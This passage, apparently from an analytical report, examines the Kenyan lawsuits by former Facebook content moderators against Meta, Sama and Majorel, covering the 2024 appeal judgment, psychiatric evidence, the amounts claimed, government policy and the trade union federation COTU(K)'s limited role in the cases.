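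### The judgment setting aside the June 2023 orders

In a June 2023 ruling, Ongaya stopped the redundancies and called Meta the principal employer. Sama, Meta and Majorel each appealed, and all three appeals succeeded in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* [2024] KECA 1152.

They complained mainly that Ongaya had decided the case before the trial. Majorel's counsel pointed out that the companies had not yet filed their responses to the petition itself. He also said the orders had kept Majorel from moderating for 25 other countries, and that it had made more than 200 of its staff redundant in December 2023. Counsel for four of the interested parties supported the appeals, arguing that moderators whose contracts were running out had never expected an extension. The Katiba Institute opposed the appeals because, without the orders, some moderators could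 have faced deportation before the trial.

Mutemi argued that Ongaya's description of Meta as the principal employer was not open to appeal, because it appeared in his reasoning but not in his orders, and parties can appeal only against orders. The judges accepted that the finding was not in the orders but rejected the argument, because the finding could still prejudice a fair trial. At the interim stage, the evidence is incomplete and no one has cross-examined the witnesses, so a judge should ask only whether the applicants meet the test for an interim injunction. The judges said Ongaya "was actually writing a final judgment" when he interpreted the contracts, identified the employer and found that the work had made some moderators ill.

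They then objected to the orders themselves. Extending every contract until the end of the case assumed that the contracts were valid and that the companies owed the moderators continued employment, but both points were in dispute. The orders on psychiatric care and immigration papers assumed duties that the moderators had yet to prove. Orders that compel someone to act, as these did, require a stronger case and special circumstances, and the judges found that Ongaya had considered neither.

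The criticism of Ongaya's reasoning is hard to rebut, because he had used the language of a final decision and any judge hearing the petition later would have had to deal with that language. But the Court of Appeal was itself careless with the orders. It described the injunctions as mandatory when several only prohibited conduct, such as retaliating against moderators for suing or rejecting applicants because they had worked through Sama. The court didn't explain why those had to be set aside too. It also faulted Ongaya for telling "the appellants" to review the law on digital work, although he had given that task to interested parties, not the companies.

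The judges set aside the ruling "in its entirety", along with every order that followed from it, and dismissed the moderators' application of 17 March 2023. Each side had to pay its own costs.

That dismissal also ended the March 2023 orders, which the court had upheld in the moderators' favour the same day, because they were to last only until a court decided the application of 17 March. The moderators could continue to sue Meta, but they no longer had any interim protection for their jobs, pay, medical care or immigration status.

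Ongaya's finding that Meta was the principal employer was no longer binding. The Court of Appeal of Kenya said expressly that the labour court should hear evidence before deciding who employed the moderators, and it did not itself find that Sama was the only employer. A trial judge could reach Ongaya's conclusion again on the same facts about SRT, supervision and pay, but would have to hear the companies' witnesses first. Statements that a Kenyan court "has found" Meta to be the moderators' employer have therefore been out of date since September 2024.

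### The psychiatric evidence of December 2024

Medical evidence had been a weak point in the moderators' case. Sama's counsel told the Court of Appeal that the moderators had produced a single medical report, about insomnia. In that report, a consultant psychiatrist named Kigamwa linked one moderator's insomnia to her work.

Much more evidence became public in December 2024. Of the 185 moderators in the claim, 144 had volunteered to be assessed by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. CNN reported that he classed 81% of those he assessed as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, also mentions anxiety and depression, and lists necrophilia, child sexual abuse and terrorism among the material the moderators had seen.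 The diagnoses were evidence in the existing litigation, though the paper's description of about 140 people suing over these illnesses could suggest a third lawsuit.

The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, generally excludes exposure through screens as a cause of PTSD but makes an exception when the exposure is part of the person's job, so content moderation can qualify.

The people who volunteered may have been sicker than those who didn't, but this can explain only part of the result. About 117 of the 144 people examined (81%) were diagnosed with severe PTSD. Even if none of the other 41 claimants had it, the rate among all 185 would still be 63%, far higher than in any ordinary workforce. The claimants also had money at stake, and Kanyanya examined them for a lawsuit, so the companies will probably ask for their own experts.

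The assessments can show that these people were ill, but without a comparison group they cannot show how many would have been ill without the moderation work. Some had fled the war in Ethiopia, and by late 2024 many had also faced job loss, unpaid wages and the fear of deportation. Sama's data annotators from the same countries would be a useful comparison group, provided they had not handled similar material.

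But the court doesn't need such a study to decide an individual's claim. Someone whose nightmares replay a particular video from the moderation queue has good evidence of what caused them, and a psychiatrist can ask about earlier trauma. The diagnoses greatly strengthen the claim that the work did harm, but they have no bearing on whether Meta or Sama was responsible for preventing it.

### How much the moderators are claiming

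The 2023 petition asked for KSh 50 million in damages for each moderator. For the 183 named petitioners this comes to KSh 9.15 billion, or about $70 million at 130 shillings to the dollar. Backdated pay and a year's salary for unfair termination would be additional. The pay claim of KSh 400,000 a month is just under $18 an hour for a 40-hour week. It looks less arbitrary given the moderators' allegation, reported in Muthoni (2026), *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, that their counterparts elsewhere earned $18 to $20 an hour, against $2.20 in Kenya.

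Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* puts the whole claim at KSh 25.9 billion, around $200 million. That is exactly KSh 140 million for each of 185 people, so the total is probably a per-person sum multiplied by 185. It is much more than the damages in the original petition and may include other parts of the claim or reflect a later amendment. Majorel's counsel told the Court of Appeal that the moderators wanted KSh 1 million each, which matches only the claim for people whom Majorel had allegedly turned away.

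The figure of $1.6 billion, which has also appeared in the press, does not fit the moderators' case, because it is eight times Nation.Africa's total and would mean nearly $9 million for every moderator. The most likely explanation is that reports confused the case with another Kenyan one against Meta, in which the petitioners asked for a fund of about KSh 200 billion for victims of hate and violence spread on Facebook. That was about $1.6 billion at the exchange rate of December 2022, when they filed.

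The other case concerns the war in Tigray. Abrham Meareg, whose father was murdered after Facebook posts attacked him, brought it with Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the High Court held that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because Facebook's content review centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. Sama's moderators worked at that centre. The labour court has the same rank as the High Court and need not follow it, but the decision gives the moderators a helpful precedent. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for argument over new evidence.

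### The government's response

Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs, and the lawsuits put it in an awkward position. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Meta's contractor, after being sued, "took its problem to the President". The investigation counted at least 12 publicly documented engagements between Kenya and global technology companies since 2023, with much of the detail hidden from the public.

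In December 2024, President William Ruto told a meeting in Nairobi that the court cases had caused Sama real trouble and that the law had been changed so that nobody could take the company to court again, TIME reported. The change was not yet law. It was in the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, which was still before the Senate.

The bill also would not have done what he promised. It was designed to make an outsourcing firm, rather than its client, answerable for claims by the firm's employees. That would protect Meta and leave Sama to face the lawsuits alone. It is unclear whether Parliament has since passed it.

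Even if the bill has become law, the two petitions may well survive. They rely on constitutional rights, which an ordinary statute cannot remove, and they concern events that predate the bill. A new law would matter more to future workers, who might find it much harder to bring a client such as Meta into an ordinary employment claim.

Gathimba argues that the government has "effectively taken the company's side". Ruto's remarks support this claim about his policy, but there is no evidence that the government has influenced the judges, who had ruled against Meta on jurisdiction less than three months before Ruto spoke.

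### The postponed rulings of February 2026

After losing on jurisdiction, Meta and Sama announced they would go to the Supreme Court. Meta asked Nduma to suspend the Arendse case in the meantime, arguing that the appeal raised a constitutional question the Supreme Court should settle first. By July 2025 he had refused, saying he had no power to assess the Court of Appeal's decision and could only "hear and determine the petition pending before it", as Nation.Africa quotes him. No Supreme Court decision on the matter is known.

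Nduma was due to rule on both the Motaung and Arendse cases on 12 February 2026. Instead the court issued a notice reading "ruling on notice", which means it will tell the parties when a new date is set. Capital News' *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reports no reason for the postponement. The moderators called the delay a setback and said they might ask the Chief Justice to intervene.

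The postponed decision probably wasn't the final verdict. Kenyan courts usually call a decision on a preliminary question a ruling and the final decision a judgment. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which republished the article, wrote in its headline that the postponement was "delaying trial". If that is right, the trial had not started, and even a win for the moderators in February would have left the main questions open. It is unclear exactly what Nduma was going to rule on.

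No later ruling is known as of early December 2026. In mid-November Ngugi reported that the Oversight Lab wanted compensation, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. By then, four and a half years had passed since Motaung sued.

### Meta's later work in Africa and the smart-glasses suit

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that Meta had moved Facebook's moderation work from Nairobi to Ghana, under the contractor Teleperformance, which had bought Majorel in 2023. Workers there made allegations like those in Kenya, of low pay, punishing targets, trauma and union-busting. Teleperformance said it ran a wellbeing programme and paid a base wage more than twice the minimum. Meta said it required its contractors to provide counselling and pay above the local industry standard.

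Sama continued to label data for Meta's AI systems, including footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In spring 2026 this work shrank drastically or stopped. *Wellbeing in Crisis*, a student paper by Heyworth at the University of Edinburgh, cites reports from April that more than 1,000 Sama workers had lost their jobs. The paper calls them content moderators, but Sama had stopped moderating content three years earlier, so most or all of them were probably annotators.

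Thirty former workers then sued Meta and Sama, as Muthoni reported on 3 August 2026. One of them, identified in court as MAE, said his job was to classify, transcribe and label images, video and audio. He alleged that from his first day the system gave him only sexual content, which was not in his job description, and that some of it involved children aged 13 and over. When he protested, he was given a non-disclosure agreement to sign. He said that he and his colleagues later worked on a project called "live AI", in which they saw bombings, gunfights and a strangling in real time through the glasses.

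The case centres on the agreement. The workers want the court to declare it void and to find that the companies violated their human rights and their right to fair labour practices. They also filed an exit form that barred them from speaking about the company or their work for five years. If the court enforces these documents, it will be difficult for anyone outside Sama to learn what annotators see. The workers have attached links to samples of the footage so the judge can view it.

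MAE says that Sama threatened staff after details of the project leaked, then declared their posts redundant and dismissed him on 30 April 2026. On 5 March Sama had told employees not to comment to journalists and to report any approach to their manager, copying the company's press address. The message shows that Sama was worried about leaks, but many companies give similar instructions. The scale of the job losses makes it unlikely that Sama was just getting rid of 30 troublemakers. But Meta may have withdrawn the work because of the leak, which would strengthen the workers' argument that they lost their jobs because they complained.

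The reported working hours are confusing. One schedule filed in court gives a seven-hour shift with 46 minutes for breaks and 28 minutes for wellbeing. From 14 January 2026 the shift was to be eight hours and 26 minutes, with the break cut to 30 minutes. A second worker, DHM, said shifts increased from eight hours to nine in "June this year", which was after MAE's dismissal. Either some of the work continued into the summer or the date is wrong.

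The compensation figures are also inconsistent. Muthoni gives the claim as KSh 3.6 billion, "or Sh100 million to each of the ex-employees", but at that rate the total for 30 people would be KSh 3 billion. The larger total would be right for 36 claimants, or for 30 claimants asking for KSh 120 million each. MAE said he had worked alongside 62 others, so more people may have joined the suit than the headline suggests, but finding out which number is wrong would require checking the petition.

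## What COTU(K) and its affiliates did

COTU(K) publicly sided with Daniel Motaung in 2022, but the main rulings in the two cases record no argument from it. A lawyer who attended an appeal hearing in May 2024 may have been acting for the federation.

### A federation of unions

COTU(K) is a federation, so its members are trade unions rather than individual workers. Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court summarised Article 41 of the country's constitution in June 2023. According to that summary, every worker has the right to form or join a union and to strike, and unions have the right to organise and to form or join a federation. The summary gives the right to collective bargaining to unions, employers and employers' organisations, but doesn't mention federations in connection with that right.

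Moderators in Nairobi therefore could not join COTU(K) directly. They needed an affiliated union willing to take them, or a new union of their own. COTU(K) could still have encouraged an affiliate to recruit them, lobbied the government, or argued for them in court.

COTU(K) can also influence which unions are registered. The Registrar of Trade Unions decides whether to register a new union, with advice from the National Labour Board. Kenya Law's *Public prosecutors have a right to form their own trade union* (2022) describes what happened when government prosecutors applied. COTU(K)'s secretary-general objected, the board advised against the union because of his objection, and the registrar rejected the application. The prosecutors went to court and, as the title indicates, established their right to a union. There is no known similar objection to a moderators' union.

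COTU(K)'s secretary-general is Francis Atwoli, a veteran trade unionist. Delegates meeting in Kisumu re-elected him unopposed in March 2026, and opponents challenged the election in court. According to *Fresh petition filed challenging Cotu's elections* (Gichigi, 2026), the labour court declined to stop the registration of the elected officials, and a day later another petitioner, Francis Awino, filed a challenge in the High Court. It is unclear how these cases ended.

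### Support for Motaung outside court

COTU(K) gave its clearest support early. The Standard's *High stakes as Cotu, 80 agencies join landmark Facebook labour dispute* reported that the federation had joined Motaung's case as an interested party and signed an open letter asking Facebook to stop intimidating him. This was apparently the 2022 letter about Facebook's attempt to stop him from talking to the press.

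By signing, COTU(K) sided with a dismissed worker against one of the world's largest companies at a time when the government was keen to attract outsourcing jobs. But signing demanded little of the federation, which was one of more than 80 signatories. The headline's "join" may overstate COTU(K)'s initiative in the lawsuit, because Motaung's petition had named it as an interested party.

Atwoli also reportedly linked outsourcing to modern slavery in his Labour Day remarks on 1 May 2023, while the moderators were waiting for Justice Ongaya to hear their application. It is unclear whether he mentioned Meta or Sama. If he didn't, the remarks are evidence of his general view of outsourcing but reveal little about his interest in this dispute.

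### COTU(K) in Motaung's case

Kenya's Court of Appeal listed COTU(K) as one of ten interested parties. When Meta asked the court in July 2023 to halt the case, the court noted that nobody represented COTU(K) or four of the others. Lawyers for another four attended only to say that their clients would not take part. Of the ten, only the Katiba Institute presented arguments.

Nearly everyone on the list stayed out, including COTU(K). The other eight that stayed out were public bodies, and COTU(K) was the only one of the nine whose purpose is to represent workers. In its defence, the hearing was about whether to pause the case, and COTU(K) did not need to attend to take part in a later trial.

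The heading of the February 2023 ruling, the Employment and Labour Relations Court of Kenya's *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), lists only Motaung, Sama and the two Meta companies. The heading must be incomplete, because the ruling also mentions an argument from the tenth interested party. COTU(K)'s absence from the heading therefore doesn't show that it had left the case by then.

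### The Arendse petition and the orders to review the law

The moderators who sued in March 2023 named COTU(K) as one of nine interested parties. According to the April ruling of the Employment and Labour Relations Court, three others were non-governmental organisations: the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the Katiba Institute and Kituo Cha Sheria. The rest were the Kenya National Human Rights and Equality Commission, which is a state body, the Attorney General, and the ministries of labour, health and foreign affairs.

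On 2 June 2023, more than ten weeks after the moderators filed their petition, Ongaya noted that the fourth to eighth interested parties, including COTU(K), had not entered an appearance, the formal step by which a party tells the court that it will take part. He recorded that all five had been served, so COTU(K) must have known about the case. Neither he nor the appeal judges gave a reason for its absence. The rulings also don't show whether COTU(K) advised moderators or spoke to ministers in private.

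Ongaya had wanted these five bodies to tell him how well Kenyan law protected digital workers. In his view, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 2007 already applied to Meta as the owner of the digital workplace, but the detailed rules were out of date. Rules from 2005 set out which hazardous jobs require medical examinations, how often workers should have them, and when an employer should move someone to other duties, but they didn't cover digital work. Ongaya also cited a publication by KIPPRA, a public policy institute, that called for a review of the Act to take account of home working and digital labour platforms.

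He therefore told the five to do the review themselves. Order 9 required them to examine the health and safety law for digital work and possible improvements to it, and to report to the court, including on how far the law protected the moderators in the case. Order 10 required a similar review of employment law and policy, covering the rights and duties of employers and employees, but did not mention a report. Both orders said the work should happen while the petition was pending, but neither set a date or specified whether the five should work together.

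The task suited the ministries better than COTU(K), which can't write regulations. But COTU(K) could have collected evidence from workers that the ministries were unlikely to have, such as whether people could attend counselling without falling behind on their targets. The moderators said Sama deducted counselling time from their shift allocation. A rule requiring regular medical examinations would not help much if workers lost production time by attending them.

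It is unclear whether anyone filed the report. The Court of Appeal of Kenya reproduced both orders in its judgment of September 2024 but did not mention a report. It objected that "once the order is complied with", nothing would remain to decide on the issue. The wording suggests that the judges thought the work had not yet been done, but they were not deciding whether anyone had complied. The labour court's file would show whether a report was filed.

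For more than 15 months, COTU(K) had a duty to review the law. That duty ended on 20 September 2024, when the two orders ceased to have effect along with the rest of Ongaya's ruling.

The appeal judges' objection is hard to follow. A report on the state of the law would have left open whether Meta or Sama had violated anyone's rights, which was for the trial to decide. The judges may have misjudged the effect because they thought Ongaya had assigned the task to the companies. He had added to the confusion by once calling the five bodies "respondents". A better objection would have been that the moderators' application for interim orders had not asked for any review of the law. Ongaya relied on an earlier Court of Appeal decision that a judge may grant a constitutional remedy that nobody requested, but that decision concerned damages for a violation the court had already found.

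Ms Akuno, counsel for the sixth to ninth interested parties, supported the companies' appeals. If the parties are numbered as in the petition, her clients were the Attorney General and three ministries. Ongaya had told all of them except the foreign ministry to review the law, and successful appeals would release them from that task. However, her recorded argument was about the extension of the moderators' contracts, not orders 9 and 10. The judgment lists no lawyer for COTU(K).

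### The lawyer for the "5th interested party"

The other appeal judgment of that day, on whether Meta could be sued, is less clear about COTU(K)'s role. Kenya's Court of Appeal recorded that a Mr Odoyo appeared for the "5th interested party" at the hearing on 20 May 2024, but did not name his client. The hearing covered two cases, each with its own list of interested parties. COTU(K) was fifth in the Arendse petition. In Motaung's case, the appeal court listed the Ministry of Health fifth, but Nation.Africa listed the Export Processing Zone Authority fifth.

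The other lawyers' clients are conflicting evidence of which case's numbering the judges used. The judges called the Katiba Institute the tenth interested party, and it was tenth only on a list in Motaung's case. On that numbering, Odoyo was not COTU(K)'s lawyer. But Akuno again appeared for the sixth to ninth parties, which suggests the numbering in the Arendse petition. There, those parties were the Attorney General and three ministries, an obvious group for one lawyer to represent. In Motaung's case, the ninth was the tax authority, which had sent a different lawyer in July 2023.

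The reference to a tenth party makes it somewhat more likely that Odoyo represented someone other than COTU(K). This is weak evidence, because the court's numbering was inconsistent even within one case. The title of its July 2023 ruling in the Arendse case, for example, puts COTU(K) first. The judgment contains no argument from Odoyo, so identifying his client would tell us whether COTU(K) attended but not what it thought.

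### The moderators' own union

The moderators organised without waiting for the federation. On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted at a meeting in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union, TIME reported. It was a second attempt to organise, four years after Sama dismissed Motaung while he was organising the Alliance.

The Communications Workers Union, an established union generally understood to be a COTU(K) affiliate, supported the new union. If it is an affiliate, its support is the closest any COTU(K) member is known to have come to organising the moderators. It would still be wrong to credit COTU(K) with that support, because under Article 41 each union decides its own programme and can help workers without a decision by the federation.

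Under Kenya's Labour Relations Act, an employer must recognise a union for bargaining once it represents a simple majority of the staff eligible to join. Because Sama had left content moderation and Majorel was recruiting other people, a union made up only of Sama's moderators would soon have had no employer to bargain with. Including people who worked for other platforms made more sense, although the union would then have needed a majority at each employer.

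It is unclear whether the Registrar of Trade Unions ever registered the new union. The organisation did outlast the vote, as Computer Weekly later described Kauna Malgwi, one of the petitioners in the Arendse case, as the chairperson of its Nigerian branch. But a Nigerian branch does not show that the union was registered in Kenya, which it would need to be before it could bargain there as a trade union.

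Some reporting has been unclear about how the union relates to the job losses. After the September 2024 judgments, the German broadcaster DW cited the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, as saying that Sama's moderators had lost their jobs after trying to form a union. This fairly describes what Motaung alleges about 2019, but it can't refer to the May 2023 vote, because Sama had announced the redundancies that January. The 2023 petition instead alleges that the redundancies were retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit, though it adds that the companies saw moderators who knew their rights as a threat.

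### Who carried the cases

The moderators brought both cases in their own names, and one Nairobi law firm, Nzili & Sumbi Advocates, represented them throughout. In the Arendse case, Kaplan & Stratton represented Meta, Walker Kontos represented Sama and Munyaka Advocates represented Majorel. Mutemi and her colleagues had to answer five appeals before the judgments of September 2024. Foxglove supported the litigation but is not on the courts' lists of parties and lawyers.

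The Katiba Institute is the best comparison for COTU(K), since it had the same status in both cases and argued against the companies in all the appeals decided in 2024. One of its lawyers, Mr Ochiel, pointed out that Meta was objecting to an order meant to notify it of the claim and let it respond. His colleague Mr Nyawa argued that dismissing a constitutional claim without a hearing was a draconian step for plain cases only. The judges largely agreed when they kept Meta in the proceedings. COTU(K) could have made similar arguments, and might have added evidence about outsourcing in other industries.

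Among other organisations, Amnesty International Kenya publicly welcomed the first ruling in Motaung's case. The Kenya Human Rights Commission and Kituo Cha Sheria were interested parties in the Arendse case, but the 2024 judgments record no argument from either.
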